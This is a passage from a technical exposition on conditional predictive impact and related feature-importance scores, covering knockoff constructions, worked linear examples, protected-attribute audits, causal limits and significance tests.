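which is almost a duplicate. Its CPI is 0.04. A fresh draw, which here amounts to a shuffle because X₃ is independent of the rest, gives 2. The model would lose about fifty times as much without X₃ as without X₁ (LOCO is 1 against 0.02), yet both features have a CPI of 0.04. X₃ scores low because two other columns in the data happen to be near-copies of each other.

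Equicorrelated knockoffs have the same s for every feature, and the derivation of CPI = 2bⱼ²s works for any number of features. For standardized features in a correct linear model, each feature's CPI is therefore its PFI multiplied by the same factor. The two scores then rank the features identically, even though the knockoff score accounts for correlation.

Candès and colleagues noted this problem in variable selection. With many features, the smallest eigenvalue tends to be extremely small, so the knockoffs are nearly indistinguishable from the originals and the procedure finds few true variables. Their alternative chooses a separate s for each feature by solving a semidefinite program, which minimizes the sum of the absolute correlations between features and their knockoffs, subject to a constraint on eigenvalues. In the three-feature example, it gives s = 0.02, 0.02 and 1, so the CPIs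 are 0.04, 0.04 and 2.

The program is too slow for very large numbers of features, so they also offer an approximation. It divides the features into blocks, ignores the correlations between blocks, solves a small program for each block, then multiplies all the resulting values by a common factor to make them valid for the true covariance matrix. If the blocks separated X₁ from X₂, that factor would be 0.02, and the score of X₃ would again fall to 0.04.

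Users of the CPI may make this choice without noticing. The manual of the R package *cpi* (Wright and Watson (2022), *Conditional Predictive Impact*) lists second-order knockoffs from the package *knockoff* as the default and does not mention s. Users can also supply a different function or a precomputed matrix of knockoffs. The size of every score depends on how the knockoffs were constructed, so a published CPI is hard to interpret unless its authors report the construction they used.

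An analyst could make every CPI equal the CFI by building a different set of knockoffs for each feature, with a fresh conditional draw for that feature and duplicates of the others. With two features, the set for X₁ uses a fresh draw of X₁ given X₂ as X̃₁ and a copy of X₂ as X̃₂. This pair satisfies the full swap condition, because swapping X₂ with its duplicate changes nothing and swapping X₁ with a fresh draw leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The duplicate is useless as a control for X₂, but the CPI of X₁ never uses X̃₂. This method requires a separate conditional draw for each feature. Barber and Candès's selection procedure could not use such sets, because it needs a useful control for every feature at once.

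### A knockoff that mirrors its original

The most extreme valid knockoff, with c = −1, reflects the feature around its conditional mean:

X̃₁ = 2rX₂ − X₁, with X̃₂ = X₂.

For example, if r = 0.5 and X₂ = 2, the conditional mean of X₁ is 1, so reflection turns an original value of 1.8 into 0.2. The normal distribution is symmetric around its mean, so the reflected values have the same distribution as the originals for every value of X₂. Reflecting twice restores the original, so swapping X₁ and its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The knockoff is fully determined by X₁ and X₂, which the definition allows.

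In the linear model, the mirror knockoff gives the highest possible CPI, 4b₁²(1 − r²). Now suppose the outcome depends on how far X₁ lies from its conditional mean in either direction, like a health risk that rises when a patient's weight is unusually high or low for their height. The outcome is Y = (X₁ − rX₂)² + ε, and the model is f = (x₁ − rx₂)². The mirror knockoff changes the sign of the deviation but not its square, so every prediction stays the same and the CPI is exactly zero, even though the model is correct and X₁ is not null.

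With a fresh draw, however, the original and replacement values of the squared deviation U² are independent, each with variance 2(1 − r²)². Their expected squared difference is twice that variance, so CFI is 4(1 − r²)², or 2.25 at r = 0.5.

For normal knockoffs between these extremes, the CPI in this quadratic model is 4(1 − r²)²(1 − c²). With the equicorrelated knockoffs at r = 0.5, where c = −1/3, it equals 2. This is a ninth below the CFI of 2.25, whereas in the linear model the same knockoffs give a CPI of 2, a third above the CFI of 1.5. The factor needed to convert a CPI into a CFI therefore depends on the shape of the model as well as on the knockoffs.

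### Replacing several features at once

Watson and Wright use the CPI of a group to test whole sets of genes. This score can be badly misleading if the analyst builds the knockoffs feature by feature.

From the covariances above, the differences between originals and knockoffs, X − X̃, have the covariance matrix

Σ + Σ − 2(Σ − diag(s)) = 2diag(s).

This matrix is diagonal, so the differences for separate features are uncorrelated. In a correct linear model, the CPI of a group is therefore 2 times the sum of bⱼ²sⱼ over its members. This equals the sum of their individual CPIs, so the group score adds no information to the individual scores.

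With r = 0.99 and both coefficients equal to 1, replacing both features with equicorrelated knockoffs gives a score of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Replacing them with a fresh joint draw, which has the same correlation but is independent of the original pair (X₁, X₂), gives a score of twice the variance of X₁ + X₂, or 2 × 3.98 = 7.96. The knockoff score makes the two features look almost unnecessary, even though they account for everything the model can predict.

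This happens because the swap condition is stricter than the group score requires. It must hold even when the analyst swaps only X₁, so X̃₁ must correlate with X₂ at 0.99, as X₁ does. Likewise, X̃₂ must correlate with X₁ at 0.99. All four variables are therefore close to one another, and the sum of the knockoffs correlates with the sum of the originals at 0.99. As a result, replacing both features removes very little of the information they share.

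If the coefficients are 1 and −1, so that the model uses the difference X₁ − X₂, the individually built knockoffs again give 0.08, but a fresh joint draw gives 0.04. Here the knockoff score is too high. The reason is that equicorrelated knockoffs with r of at least 0.5 satisfy

X̃₁ − X̃₂ = −(X₁ − X₂)

exactly. They mirror the difference between the two features, so a model that used (x₁ − x₂)² would have a group CPI of zero. The semidefinite program leads to the same knockoffs for these two features. Mirroring is therefore not limited to specially designed knockoffs: with two strongly correlated features, both standard constructions produce it.

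Hooker and Mentch point out that the joint importance of two features cannot be recovered from any of the single-feature measures they studied. For example, changing b₂ from 1 to −1 reduces the pair's joint score from 7.96 to 0.04 but leaves every single-feature score in the table unchanged.

Group knockoffs solve the problem by relaxing the swap condition. Swapping whole groups with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged, but swapping part of a group may change it. In the Gaussian formula, a block-diagonal matrix S with one block per group replaces diag(s). Neither S nor 2Σ − S may have a negative eigenvalue. In the linear model, a group's CPI is 2bᵀSb, where b contains the group's coefficients and S here is the group's block. For the pair, this block can equal the pair's covariance matrix. The pair's knockoffs are then a fresh joint draw, and its score is 7.96. If X₃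 forms a group by itself, its s can be 1 at the same time, which gives it a score of 2. Correlations between groups still limit the choice of S, just as correlations between features limit s.

However, group knockoffs are valid only for their own grouping. In the example, X̃₁ is independent of X₂, so replacing only X₁ with X̃₁ amounts to shuffling X₁, and the score is 2 again. An analyst who wants scores for both single features and groups needs separate knockoffs for each. The *cpi* package accepts a list of groups, but its knockoff function receives only the feature matrix, so the analyst has to generate group knockoffs separately and supply the knockoff matrix.

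### The factor of two and the total Sobol index

LOCO is half of CFI in every row of the table. This is true of any optimal model under squared error, linear or not. Let m(X) be the mean of the outcome given all the features. When the other features are fixed, m(X) still varies with Xⱼ. Let V be the average of this remaining variance.

Without Xⱼ, the best prediction is the mean of m(X) over the values Xⱼ can take given the other features. The expected squared distance from m(X) to that mean is V, so LOCO = V. CFI keeps the original model and replaces Xⱼ with a random draw, so it compares m(X) with a second, independent value from the same distribution. Both values have variance V around the same mean, so their expected squared difference is 2V. CFI is therefore 2V, and the extra V comes from the randomness of the draw.

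V is the feature's total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis, which studies how a simulation's inputs affect its output. It is the output variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed. In the two-feature example, V is b₁²(1 − r²). Many authors report the index as a share of the total variance.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the later version of Hooker and Mentch's 2019 paper, omits the factor of two in its second theorem. That theorem states that conditional importance equals "dropped" importance (the paper's name for LOCO) under squared error when the model is optimal. The third theorem, for linear models, gives conditional importance as twice dropped importance, a result already in the 2019 version. Reyero Lobo and colleagues corrected the second theorem. The error does not affect the paper's finding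 that the two measures rank features in the same order, since doubling every score leaves the order unchanged.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues derived the correction from a more general score called Sobol-CPI, where CPI stands for conditional permutation importance. For each test case, they draw the feature afresh several times, average the model's predictions over the draws, and compute the loss of that average. With n draws, the average prediction has variance V/n around the right value, so the score tends to V + V/n, or (1 + 1/n)V, as the samples grow. One draw gives 2V, the ordinary CFI, and a hundred draws give 1.01V. Multiplying by n/(n + 1) removes the excess and gives an estimate of the total Sobol index that requires no refitting. They found that few draws are better for recognizing null features, while many are slightly better for estimating the size of an effect.

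Halving a knockoff score does not generally have the same effect. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor's score is twice the total index if the substitute is a conditional draw, and they extend the result to knockoffs generated after transforming each feature to a normal scale. The table contradicts this extension, because at r = 0.5 exact normal knockoffs give a score of 2, while twice the total index is 1.5. The two are equal only if s = 1 − r², which requires the knockoff to be independent of the original given the other features. The definition of a knockoff does not ensure this. Their test case used a correlation of 0.9, where the table's values are 0.40 and 0.38, so it was unlikely to reveal the difference.

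The factor of two between CFI and LOCO is also specific to squared error. In the earlier example, a coin toss moves the chance of a yes from 60 to 90 per cent, and the best prediction without the toss is 75 per cent. Under squared loss on the probabilities, LOCO is 0.15² = 0.0225 and CFI is 0.045, a ratio of 2. Under cross-entropy, LOCO is about 0.063 and CFI about 0.134, a ratio of 2.1.

Some papers include the factor of two in the definition. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) defines conditional permutation importance as half the rise in risk, so that it has the same target as LOCO. The paper also abbreviates this measure as "CPI", so numbers published under that name can differ by a factor of two even when the method and the data are the same.

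Du and colleagues are mainly concerned that the target leaves out the variance that features explain jointly. In the pair with r = 0.99 and coefficients of 1, the two features together explain a variance of 3.98, but each has a total Sobol index of only 0.02 because almost all of the explained variance is shared. Du and colleagues consider this appropriate for choosing which features to collect or keep, since one of the two is nearly redundant. To describe which inputs carry a model's predictive signal, they propose dividing the shared part among the features. In the linear normal case, their method reproduces a classical decomposition of explained variance, which here assigns 1.99 to each feature.

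### Models with the wrong coefficients

A fitted model's coefficients, a₁ and a₂, rarely equal the true coefficients, b₁ and b₂, exactly. When they differ, the original error includes (b₁ − a₁)X₁ + (b₂ − a₂)X₂, so the product of that error and the change in prediction no longer averages to zero.

For a knockoff, the difference X₁ − X̃₁ has covariance s with X₁ and covariance 0 with X₂, since the original and the knockoff have the same relation to X₂. The squared change contributes 2a₁²s and the product contributes 2a₁(b₁ − a₁)s. They add up to

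CPI = 2a₁b₁s.

The same steps give

CFI = 2a₁b₁(1 − r²) and PFI = 2a₁(b₁ + r(b₂ − a₂)).

The conditional scores therefore depend on the product of the model's coefficient and the true coefficient. The error in the other coefficient, b₂ − a₂, affects only PFI.

Suppose that r = 0.9 and both true coefficients are 1, but the model has 0.5 and 1.5. Because the features are so similar, this model is nearly as good as the correct one. Its risk is only 0.05 higher, while the variance of the predictable part of the outcome is 3.8. The scores change much more:

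| Model | PFI of X₁ | PFI of X₂ | CPI of X₁ | CPI of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 0.55 | 4.35 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two CPIs differ by a factor of 3, as do the model's coefficients, while the PFIs differ by a factor of almost 8. The two features matter equally in the population, but neither pair of scores for the second model shows this.

If X₁ is null (b₁ = 0), both of its conditional scores are zero, but its PFI is 2a₁r(b₂ − a₂), which is positive if the model has shifted some of X₂'s weight to a positively correlated X₁.

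## Counterexamples: when the score misses or misstates a model's use of a feature

A feature can have a CPI of zero even when the model gets all its predictive power from that feature. In the linear formula CPI = 2a₁b₁s, the score is zero if any factor is zero, but only a₁, the model's coefficient, is a property of the model. The score is negative if a₁ and the true coefficient b₁ have opposite signs. A small example of each case shows what the CPI reveals about the model.

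### Four small models

Suppose an employer predicts job performance from an applicant's age, although performance depends only on experience. Age is then a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with something else. Let experience X₁ and age X₂ be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, let performance be Y = X₁ + ε, where ε is independent noise with mean zero, and let the model be f = x₂. The model predicts fairly well, with an expected squared error of 0.2 plus the variance of ε, compared with 1 plus that variance for a model that predicts the average for every applicant. Age accounts for the whole improvement because it is the only feature the model uses.

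Shuffling age raises the expected squared distance between X₁ and the prediction from 0.2 to 2, so the PFI of age is 1.8. A knockoff of age correlates with experience at 0.9, just as age does, so the distance stays at 0.2 and the CPI is zero. Replacing age with a fresh conditional draw still changes the predictions (the mean squared difference between old and new is 0.38), but the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. Experience also has a CPI of zero, because the model doesn't use it, so neither feature has a positive CPI even though the model explains 80 per cent of the predictable variance.

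An exact copy of a feature also makes its CPI zero, but for a different reason. Let X₂ = X₁, Y = X₁ + ε and f = x₁. Here f is the best possible model, and shuffling X₁ raises its risk by 2. But the knockoff of X₁ must equal X₁, so replacing X₁ with its knockoff changes no predictions.

In the earlier example with Y = X₁ and f = −x₁, the score was −2 because the model's predictions have the opposite sign to Y. Suppose an analyst tests this score on 100 cases, with fresh draws as knockoffs. The differences in loss have a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the standard error is about 0.49 and the t-statistic is about −4. Watson and Wright's one-sided test gives a p-value above 0.999, even though the feature determines every prediction. A two-sided test would detect it easily. Such a model might arise if the relationship between the feature and the outcome changes sign between the training data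 and the population where the analyst tests the model.

Finally, the feature may have no effect on the function's output, as with experience in the employer's model. Replacing the feature's values then leaves every prediction unchanged, so PFI and CPI are both zero, even though experience accounts for everything predictable about the outcome.

| Example | Feature | PFI | CPI | Mean squared change in prediction after shuffling |
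|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: Y = X₁ + ε, f = x₂, correlation 0.9 | X₂ | 1.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Exact copy: Y = X₁ + ε, f = x₁, X₂ = X₁ | X₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong sign: Y = X₁, f = −x₁ | X₁ | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Ignored: Y = X₁ + ε, f = x₂, correlation 0.9 | X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares predictions with other predictions, not with the outcome. Borgonovo and colleagues note that half this quantity, a version of the total index computed with shuffled values, is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. PFI can be zero even when the model does depend on it. For example, if the outcome is pure noise and the model is f = x₁, both PFI and CPI are zero, although the model uses only X₁.

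### What the score measures

The CPI measures how much loss the model avoids on realistic data by using information found only in that feature, not how strongly the function responds to the feature. In the linear example, doubling the model's coefficient quadruples the mean squared change in prediction but only doubles the CPI.

The CPI measures the loss a model avoids by using the real feature instead of a substitute, which differs from the loss it avoids by using the feature at all. Suppose Y = X₁ and the model overreacts, with f = 3x₁. Its expected squared error is 4, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. Replacing x₁ with a fresh draw raises the error to 10, so the CPI is 6, three times the score of the perfect model f = x₁. A feature can therefore score high even when the model would do better without it.

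Watson and Wright's intuition for knockoffs is that a feature may be safely removed from the final model if it does not significantly outperform its knockoff. In the proxy example, removing age is safe only if the learner trains again with experience available. If the employer fixes age at its average without retraining, the model predicts the same value for everyone and its expected squared error rises by 0.8. In the example with an exact copy, the analyst can remove either feature and retrain, but removing both because both score zero would leave nothing to predict from.

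### Auditing for a protected attribute

These distinctions matter when an auditor checks whether a model depends on a protected attribute, such as age, sex or ethnicity. The employer's model scores every applicant by age alone, yet an audit based on the CPI would not detect this. The CPI of zero correctly reflects that age adds no information beyond experience, but the auditor wants to know whether age affects the predictions.

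The score with fresh draws also depends on which columns the test data contain, even when the model, the applicants and their outcomes stay the same. If the employer has not recorded experience, the sampler has nothing to condition on, so a fresh draw of age amounts to a shuffle and the score is 1.8. If the data contain experience with a measurement error of variance v, the score is 1.8v/(1 + v), which is 0.9 when the error varies as much as experience itself. PFI is 1.8 in every case.

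A company could therefore lower the score of a protected attribute by adding columns that its model ignores. Scores may also change by accident if an analyst deletes columns that a lasso ignores before computing the CPI. An audit report should list the conditioning features, including any that the model does not use. The auditor can also score age and experience as a group, which gives 1.8 if both are replaced with a fresh joint draw.

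Often the protected attribute is not an input to the model. Some developers leave it out deliberately, a policy known as "fairness through unawareness", but a model can partly reconstruct it from correlated features that seem harmless. König and colleagues point out that neither PFI nor CFI can expose this indirect influence, because both always give a score of zero to a feature the model does not use.

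Some conditional methods do credit such features. Shapley values, for example, divide a single prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the values could be revealed. The "interventional" version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, much as shuffling does, while the "observational" version uses their distribution given the known ones. For the employer's model, the interventional version credits the whole prediction x₂ to age. The observational version credits 0.45x₁ to experience, which the model ignores, and the remaining x₂ − 0.45x₁ to age.

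Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed the same effect with US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under the observational version because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest using this property to detect hidden dependence on a protected attribute, although they note that a simple correlation analysis can also identify proxies. By contrast, the CPI never credits a feature that the function ignores, but it can give zero to one that the function uses.

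### Relative feature importance

König and colleagues let the analyst choose which variables to condition on. Their relative feature importance (RFI) measures the rise in risk when Xⱼ is replaced by X̃ⱼ, as PFI and CFI do, but it draws X̃ⱼ from the distribution of Xⱼ given a chosen set of variables G. Given G, the draw is independent of the outcome and of any features outside G. RFI equals PFI when G is empty and CFI when G contains all the other features. G may also include variables that were unavailable when the model was trained. In the employer's case, the RFI of age is 1.8 when G is empty and 0 when G contains experience.

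They show how this can reveal indirect influence in a simulation with four features. X₁ affects X₂, which affects X₃, and X₁ also affects X₄. The outcome is X₃ + X₄ plus noise. All effects have a coefficient of 1, and the noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, except for 0.3 in X₃ and 0.5 in the outcome. A linear regression on 90,000 cases recovered nearly the correct function, x₃ + x₄, so X₁ and X₂ scored zero whatever the conditioning set. The scores of X₃ and X₄, however, depended on the set. For the exact function and fresh draws, each score is twice the variance that the feature retains once the variables in G are fixed:

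| Conditioning set G | RFI of X₃ | RFI of X₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (PFI) | 4.18 | 4 |
| X₁ | 2.18 | 2 |
| X₂ | 0.18 | 3 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.18 | 2 |

Suppose X₁ is a protected attribute and X₂ is a qualification that the auditor accepts as a legitimate criterion. Conditioning on X₁ lowers the scores of both X₃ and X₄, so both features carry information related to the attribute. To allow for the qualification, the auditor conditions on X₂ first and then adds X₁. The score of X₃ stays at 0.18, because X₃ is related to the attribute only through the qualification. The score of X₄ falls from 3 to 2, so X₄ is related to the attribute in a way that the qualification does not explain.

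König and colleagues prove that if adding variables to G changes the score, the feature must depend on those variables given the ones already in G. However, an unchanged score does not rule out indirect influence. Suppose X₁ is the protected attribute and X₄ = X₁ + U, where X₁ and U are independent with variance 1. Let Y = U + ε, and let the model be f = x₄. Each additional unit of X₁ raises the prediction by one unit, and the correlation between X₁ and the predictions is 0.71. The RFI of X₄ is still 2 whether the set is empty or contains X₁. In this model the attribute only adds error, so preserving its link with X₄ does not reduce the loss. To find harmful as well as useful influence, the auditor has to examine the predictions directly.

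In *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, Hansen (2023) questions whether model-agnostic audits, which work with any kind of model, are valid in high-stakes settings where people dispute the values involved or have conflicting interests. She focuses on plots of how predictions vary with a feature but argues that the problem is general. The employer's case supports her concern, because whoever chooses the columns can move the score for age anywhere between 0 and 1.8.

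### The objection to impossible inputs

PFI detects the employer's use of age, which may make it the better tool for audits, but its critics object that it evaluates the model on inputs that could never occur. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* gives the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues give other examples of impossible inputs, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

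Shuffling can make such combinations common. In the employer's data, age and experience, both in standard units, differ by more than 1.34 in only about 0.3 per cent of real cases, but in about 34 per cent of cases after shuffling. A flexible model has had little or no training data there, so its predictions depend on how the learner extrapolates.

Borgonovo and colleagues show how large the effect can be with the Boston housing data, which cover 506 districts. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions that explained about 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The total variance of house values is only about 84, so the model with ZN shuffled did far worse than predicting the average for every district. ZN scored 0.72 with conditional draws and 54 with knockoffs. This gap suggests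 that at least one of the samplers was inaccurate, so the knockoff score may also include some extrapolation.

Defenders of shuffling reply that unrealistic inputs reveal what the function computes. When two features are identical, X₁ = X₂, and the outcome is Y = X₁ + ε, the functions x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ make identical predictions on all real data, so X₁ has a CPI of zero in each. Its PFI is 2, 0 and 200 respectively. For someone interested only in predictions on real data, the 200 is an artefact. But if the features are readings from two sensors and the first develops a fault, 10x₁ − 9x₂ will multiply its error by ten. The high PFI reflects this sensitivity, which the CPI misses. König and colleagues similarly write that a smaller conditioning set leads to more extrapolation but gives more insight into the model's mechanism, which is "highly desirable" for purposes like safety.

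Chen and colleagues defend the interventional approach, which they call "true to the model", for cases where people need to understand a particular model, such as applicants whom a bank has refused a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a lending platform. For each applicant they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. However, the test favoured that ranking by construction, because for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change that results from setting the feature to its average. The test still shows that finding out how a change in one input would affect the model's output requires a method that changes one input at a time.

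*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, which criticizes permutation importance, distinguishes two uses of it. The first is to summarize a known, fixed function, and the paper accepts that whether this is appropriate depends on the application. The second is to calculate the score for a trained model as an estimate of the score for the unknown true relationship. The paper concerns this second use and says that it is not conducting a "model audit". It reports that extrapolation biases the estimate, making the scores of correlated features too high, increasingly so as the correlation rises. An analyst who repeatedly removes the feature with the lowest score may then keep two nearly redundant features and discard a more useful one. The paper recommends drawing the feature conditionally and also retraining the model, which suits the second use but would replace the model that an auditor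 needs to examine.

The objection also matters less for some models than others. The employer's model does not use experience, so an unusual combination of age and experience cannot affect its predictions. Its PFI of 1.8 comes entirely from breaking the link between age and the outcome. When the model contains x₁ − x₂ and the two features are identical and unrelated to the outcome, PFI comes entirely from impossible inputs. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, but an auditor can check by comparing the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues did this for ZN and found that shuffling produced a long tail of implausible house values.

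### The objection about near-duplicates

Critics of conditional scores object that near-duplicate features all score close to zero, however strongly the model depends on them. Du and colleagues give the example of the model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with identical features x₁ and x₂, which both have a conditional score of zero for any β₁ and β₂. They warn that users could mistake such features for irrelevant ones.

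The duplication can also be nonlinear and run in only one direction. In another of their examples, U has a distribution symmetric around zero, X₂ = U and X₁ = U². If the outcome depends only on X₁, and the model correctly uses only X₁, both features still score zero, X₁ because X₂ determines it and X₂ because the model ignores it. The correlation between U and U² is zero, so a table of correlations would not reveal this duplication.

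One reply is that the low scores are correct for the measure's purpose. If two laboratory tests give the same information, a hospital that already performs one gains nothing from buying the other. Du and colleagues accept this and object only to using such scores to describe which inputs carry the predictive signal.

The gene experiment of Chen and colleagues shows why that purpose matters in research. Using the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they spread credit over correlated genes. Chen and colleagues call this being "true to the data". Their result does not apply to the CPI, although the phrase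 seems to fit it because it also keeps its inputs realistic. The CPI gives no credit to genes that the lasso dropped, and little to a gene that the lasso kept if the other genes nearly determine it.

They also found that an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features, recovered a similar number of genes with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the observational values took six hours. For this kind of search, changing the model may be more practical than changing the score.

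The analyst can also score the near-duplicates as a group, as in the exact calculations, or leave the duplicate out of the conditioning set G. With an exact copy, the RFI of X₁ is 0 if G contains X₂ and 2 if it does not. Reporting both figures shows that the model depends on X₁ and that X₁ is redundant. However, the analyst must first find out which features duplicate one another, which can be difficult when the duplication is non-linear or involves many features.

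Du and colleagues' own score avoids the zeros, but it does not show which copy a model uses. It converts the features into independent components, calculates the importance of each component, and assigns it back to the original features. For two identical features with variance 1, one such conversion gives each a score of (β₁ + β₂)². Both copies therefore score 1 whether the function is x₁ or x₂, even though each function uses only one of them. Du and colleagues accept this because they aim to measure the signal in the population.

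The size of Du and colleagues' score also depends on how the analyst constructs the components. With both coefficients equal to 1, that conversion gives each copy a score of 4, although the total explained variance is also 4. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, the two scores added up to the explained variance. Du and colleagues state that their measure is a family of quantities and that changing the settings changes what it estimates. An auditor who chooses it over the CPI would get a score that depends on these settings instead of on the conditioning set.

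### Why neither score is a causal effect

A feature's causal effect on the outcome is the change in the outcome that would result from changing the feature in the world. Computing PFI or CPI changes only the feature's value in the model's input and leaves the recorded outcome the same. For example, changing an applicant's age in a spreadsheet does not change how well that person works. Replacing the value does have a causal effect on the prediction, but the score measures the change in loss, which also depends on how the original features relate to the outcome.

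A feature can have a large effect on the outcome and still score zero. In König and colleagues' simulation with four features, raising X₁ by one unit raises the outcome by two units, one through X₃ and one through X₄. X₁ adds no further information to a model that includes X₃ and X₄, so it scores zero under both measures.

Conversely, a feature that has no effect on the outcome can receive a positive score when a hidden common cause links the two. In the paper's second simulation, a variable C, unavailable during training, affects X₂, X₃ and the outcome. X₁ and X₂ also affect the outcome directly, but changing X₃ would not change it. The fitted model, 1.0x₁ + 1.17x₂ + 0.67x₃, still uses X₃ because X₃ carries information about C. For the best linear model, the PFI of X₃ is 1.11 and its CFI is 0.67. If an auditor has data on C and calculates RFI with C in the conditioning set, the score of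 X₃ falls to zero. The score of X₂ falls only from 5.44 to 2.33, because X₂ affects the outcome directly.

Conditioning on every available variable removes the influence of recorded common causes, but it does not solve the problem in general because it also hides effects that pass through other features, as with X₁ in the first simulation. Deciding which variables to include requires knowledge of the causal structure, which the scores do not provide.

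The causal structure matters even if the analyst only wants to know how a change in the world would alter the model's predictions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares several ways two features can become correlated. If they share a common cause, the causal values equal those that ignore the correlation, because changing one feature leaves the other as it was. If the two features affect each other, the causal values equal the conditional ones. The right way to replace a feature's values can therefore differ between two data sets with the same correlations.

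## Statistical theory: tests and estimated knockoffs

With exact knockoffs, a null feature has a CPI of zero in the population, but its average over a finite test set will usually be a little above or below zero. The analyst therefore needs a significance test to judge whether a positive score could be noise. The analyst also has to estimate the distribution used to generate the knockoffs, and errors in that estimate can move a null feature's score away from zero however large the test set is.

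### The t-test and the sign-flip test

Watson and Wright use a paired, one-sided t-test, which divides the average difference in loss by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. In the worked example, the differences were 2, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.736, so the standard error is 0.368 and t is 2.72. With 3 degrees of freedom, the probability of a t at least this large by chance alone is about 0.04. The one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 − 2.353 × 0.368 = 0.13 upwards.

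That p-value relies on the differences being normally distributed. This matters less in larger samples, because averages of many independent differences are approximately normal. Watson and Wright consider the t-test roughly equivalent to a test based on the normal distribution from about 30 cases. The analyst can use the same theory to work out how many test cases to collect. Detecting an average difference of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80 per cent probability, at the 5 per cent level, takes about 620.

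For small samples they use an exact test that goes back to Fisher. Swapping the labels "original" and "knockoff" in one case reverses the sign of its difference. The test computes the average for every possible combination of signs and reports the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the observed one. Four cases allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations. All four observed differences are positive, so no other combination reaches the observed average of 1, and the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value four cases can give, so the test needs at least one more case to reach the 5 per cent level. The t-test reaches that level with the same data, but only by assuming normality.

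With more cases, there are soon too many combinations to enumerate, so the analyst samples them at random. Watson and Wright calculate that 250,000 random combinations keep the standard error of the p-value at or below 0.001.

The stated null hypothesis for this test is that the original value does not give a lower loss than the knockoff in any single case. Few analysts would want to test that, since even a useless feature beats its knockoff in some cases by luck. The definition of a knockoff gives a better justification for the test. If the feature is null, swapping it with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the original, the knockoff, the other features and the outcome unchanged. The swap also turns each difference Δ into −Δ. A null feature is therefore as likely to produce a difference of 2 as one of −2, and the signs in independent test cases behave like fair coin tosses. This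 makes the sign-flip test exact for a null feature at any sample size, with any loss and any model trained on other data. The same argument holds for fresh draws from the feature's conditional distribution.

A test that assumes the loss difference is symmetric under the null hypothesis requires a single knockoff per case. Averaging the loss over ten knockoffs before subtracting the original loss makes the score less noisy, but the average varies less than a single loss, so the difference may no longer be symmetric. The t-test is still valid in large samples because the expected difference remains zero.

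### The dispute over the t-test

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the t-test is invalid for null features, the ones it is meant to screen out. As the training data grow, a good model stops using a null feature. Replacing that feature then hardly changes the predictions, so the differences in loss shrink towards zero and the variance of the score vanishes faster than the usual theory assumes. They conclude that the score has no normal limit on which to base a test. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) repeat the objection in *Semi-knockoffs*.

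Shrinking the differences does not by itself invalidate a t-test. Dividing every difference by 1,000 also divides their average and standard error by 1,000, so t stays the same. For a fixed model and exact knockoffs, the differences remain independent and symmetric around zero whatever their size, and Watson and Wright's test works in large samples.

The t-test can still fail if the model uses the null feature so rarely that almost all the loss differences are zero. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the knockoff changes the loss in only three of 100 test cases. Each of those three differences is 1 or −1, and for a null feature all three are 1 with probability 1/8. When all three are 1, t is 1.75, above the critical value of 1.66, so the t-test rejects in 12.5 per cent of samples with three nonzero differences instead of 5 per cent. The sign-flip test gives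 a p-value of 1/8 when all three are 1 and does not reject.

Inexact knockoffs cause the more serious problem. They bias the score of a null feature, and a small bias can look significant if the standard error is small.

### A biased sampler in a linear model

A model with two features shows when this happens. Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal with correlation r, and let Y = X₂ + ε, where the noise has variance 1, so X₁ is null. The model is f = ax₁ + (1 − g)x₂: it puts a weight of a on the null feature and underestimates the coefficient of X₂ by g. The sampler draws a fresh value of X₁ given X₂ but assumes a correlation of q instead of r. Under squared error, the expected score of X₁ is then

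2ag(r − q).

The bias disappears if the sampler is right (q = r) or if the model ignores the null feature (a = 0). This is the double robustness that Reyero Lobo and colleagues proved. In this example, the bias also disappears if the coefficient for X₂ is correct (g = 0).

The t-test is more sensitive. For small a, the standard deviation of the differences is about 2|a|√(2(1 − qr)), which is also proportional to a. The weight on the null feature therefore cancels when the test divides the score by its standard error. The table shows how often the t-test wrongly rejects at the 5 per cent level when r = 0.9, q = 0.8 and g = 0.2.

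| Weight a on the null feature | Expected score | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 8% | 21% | 84% |
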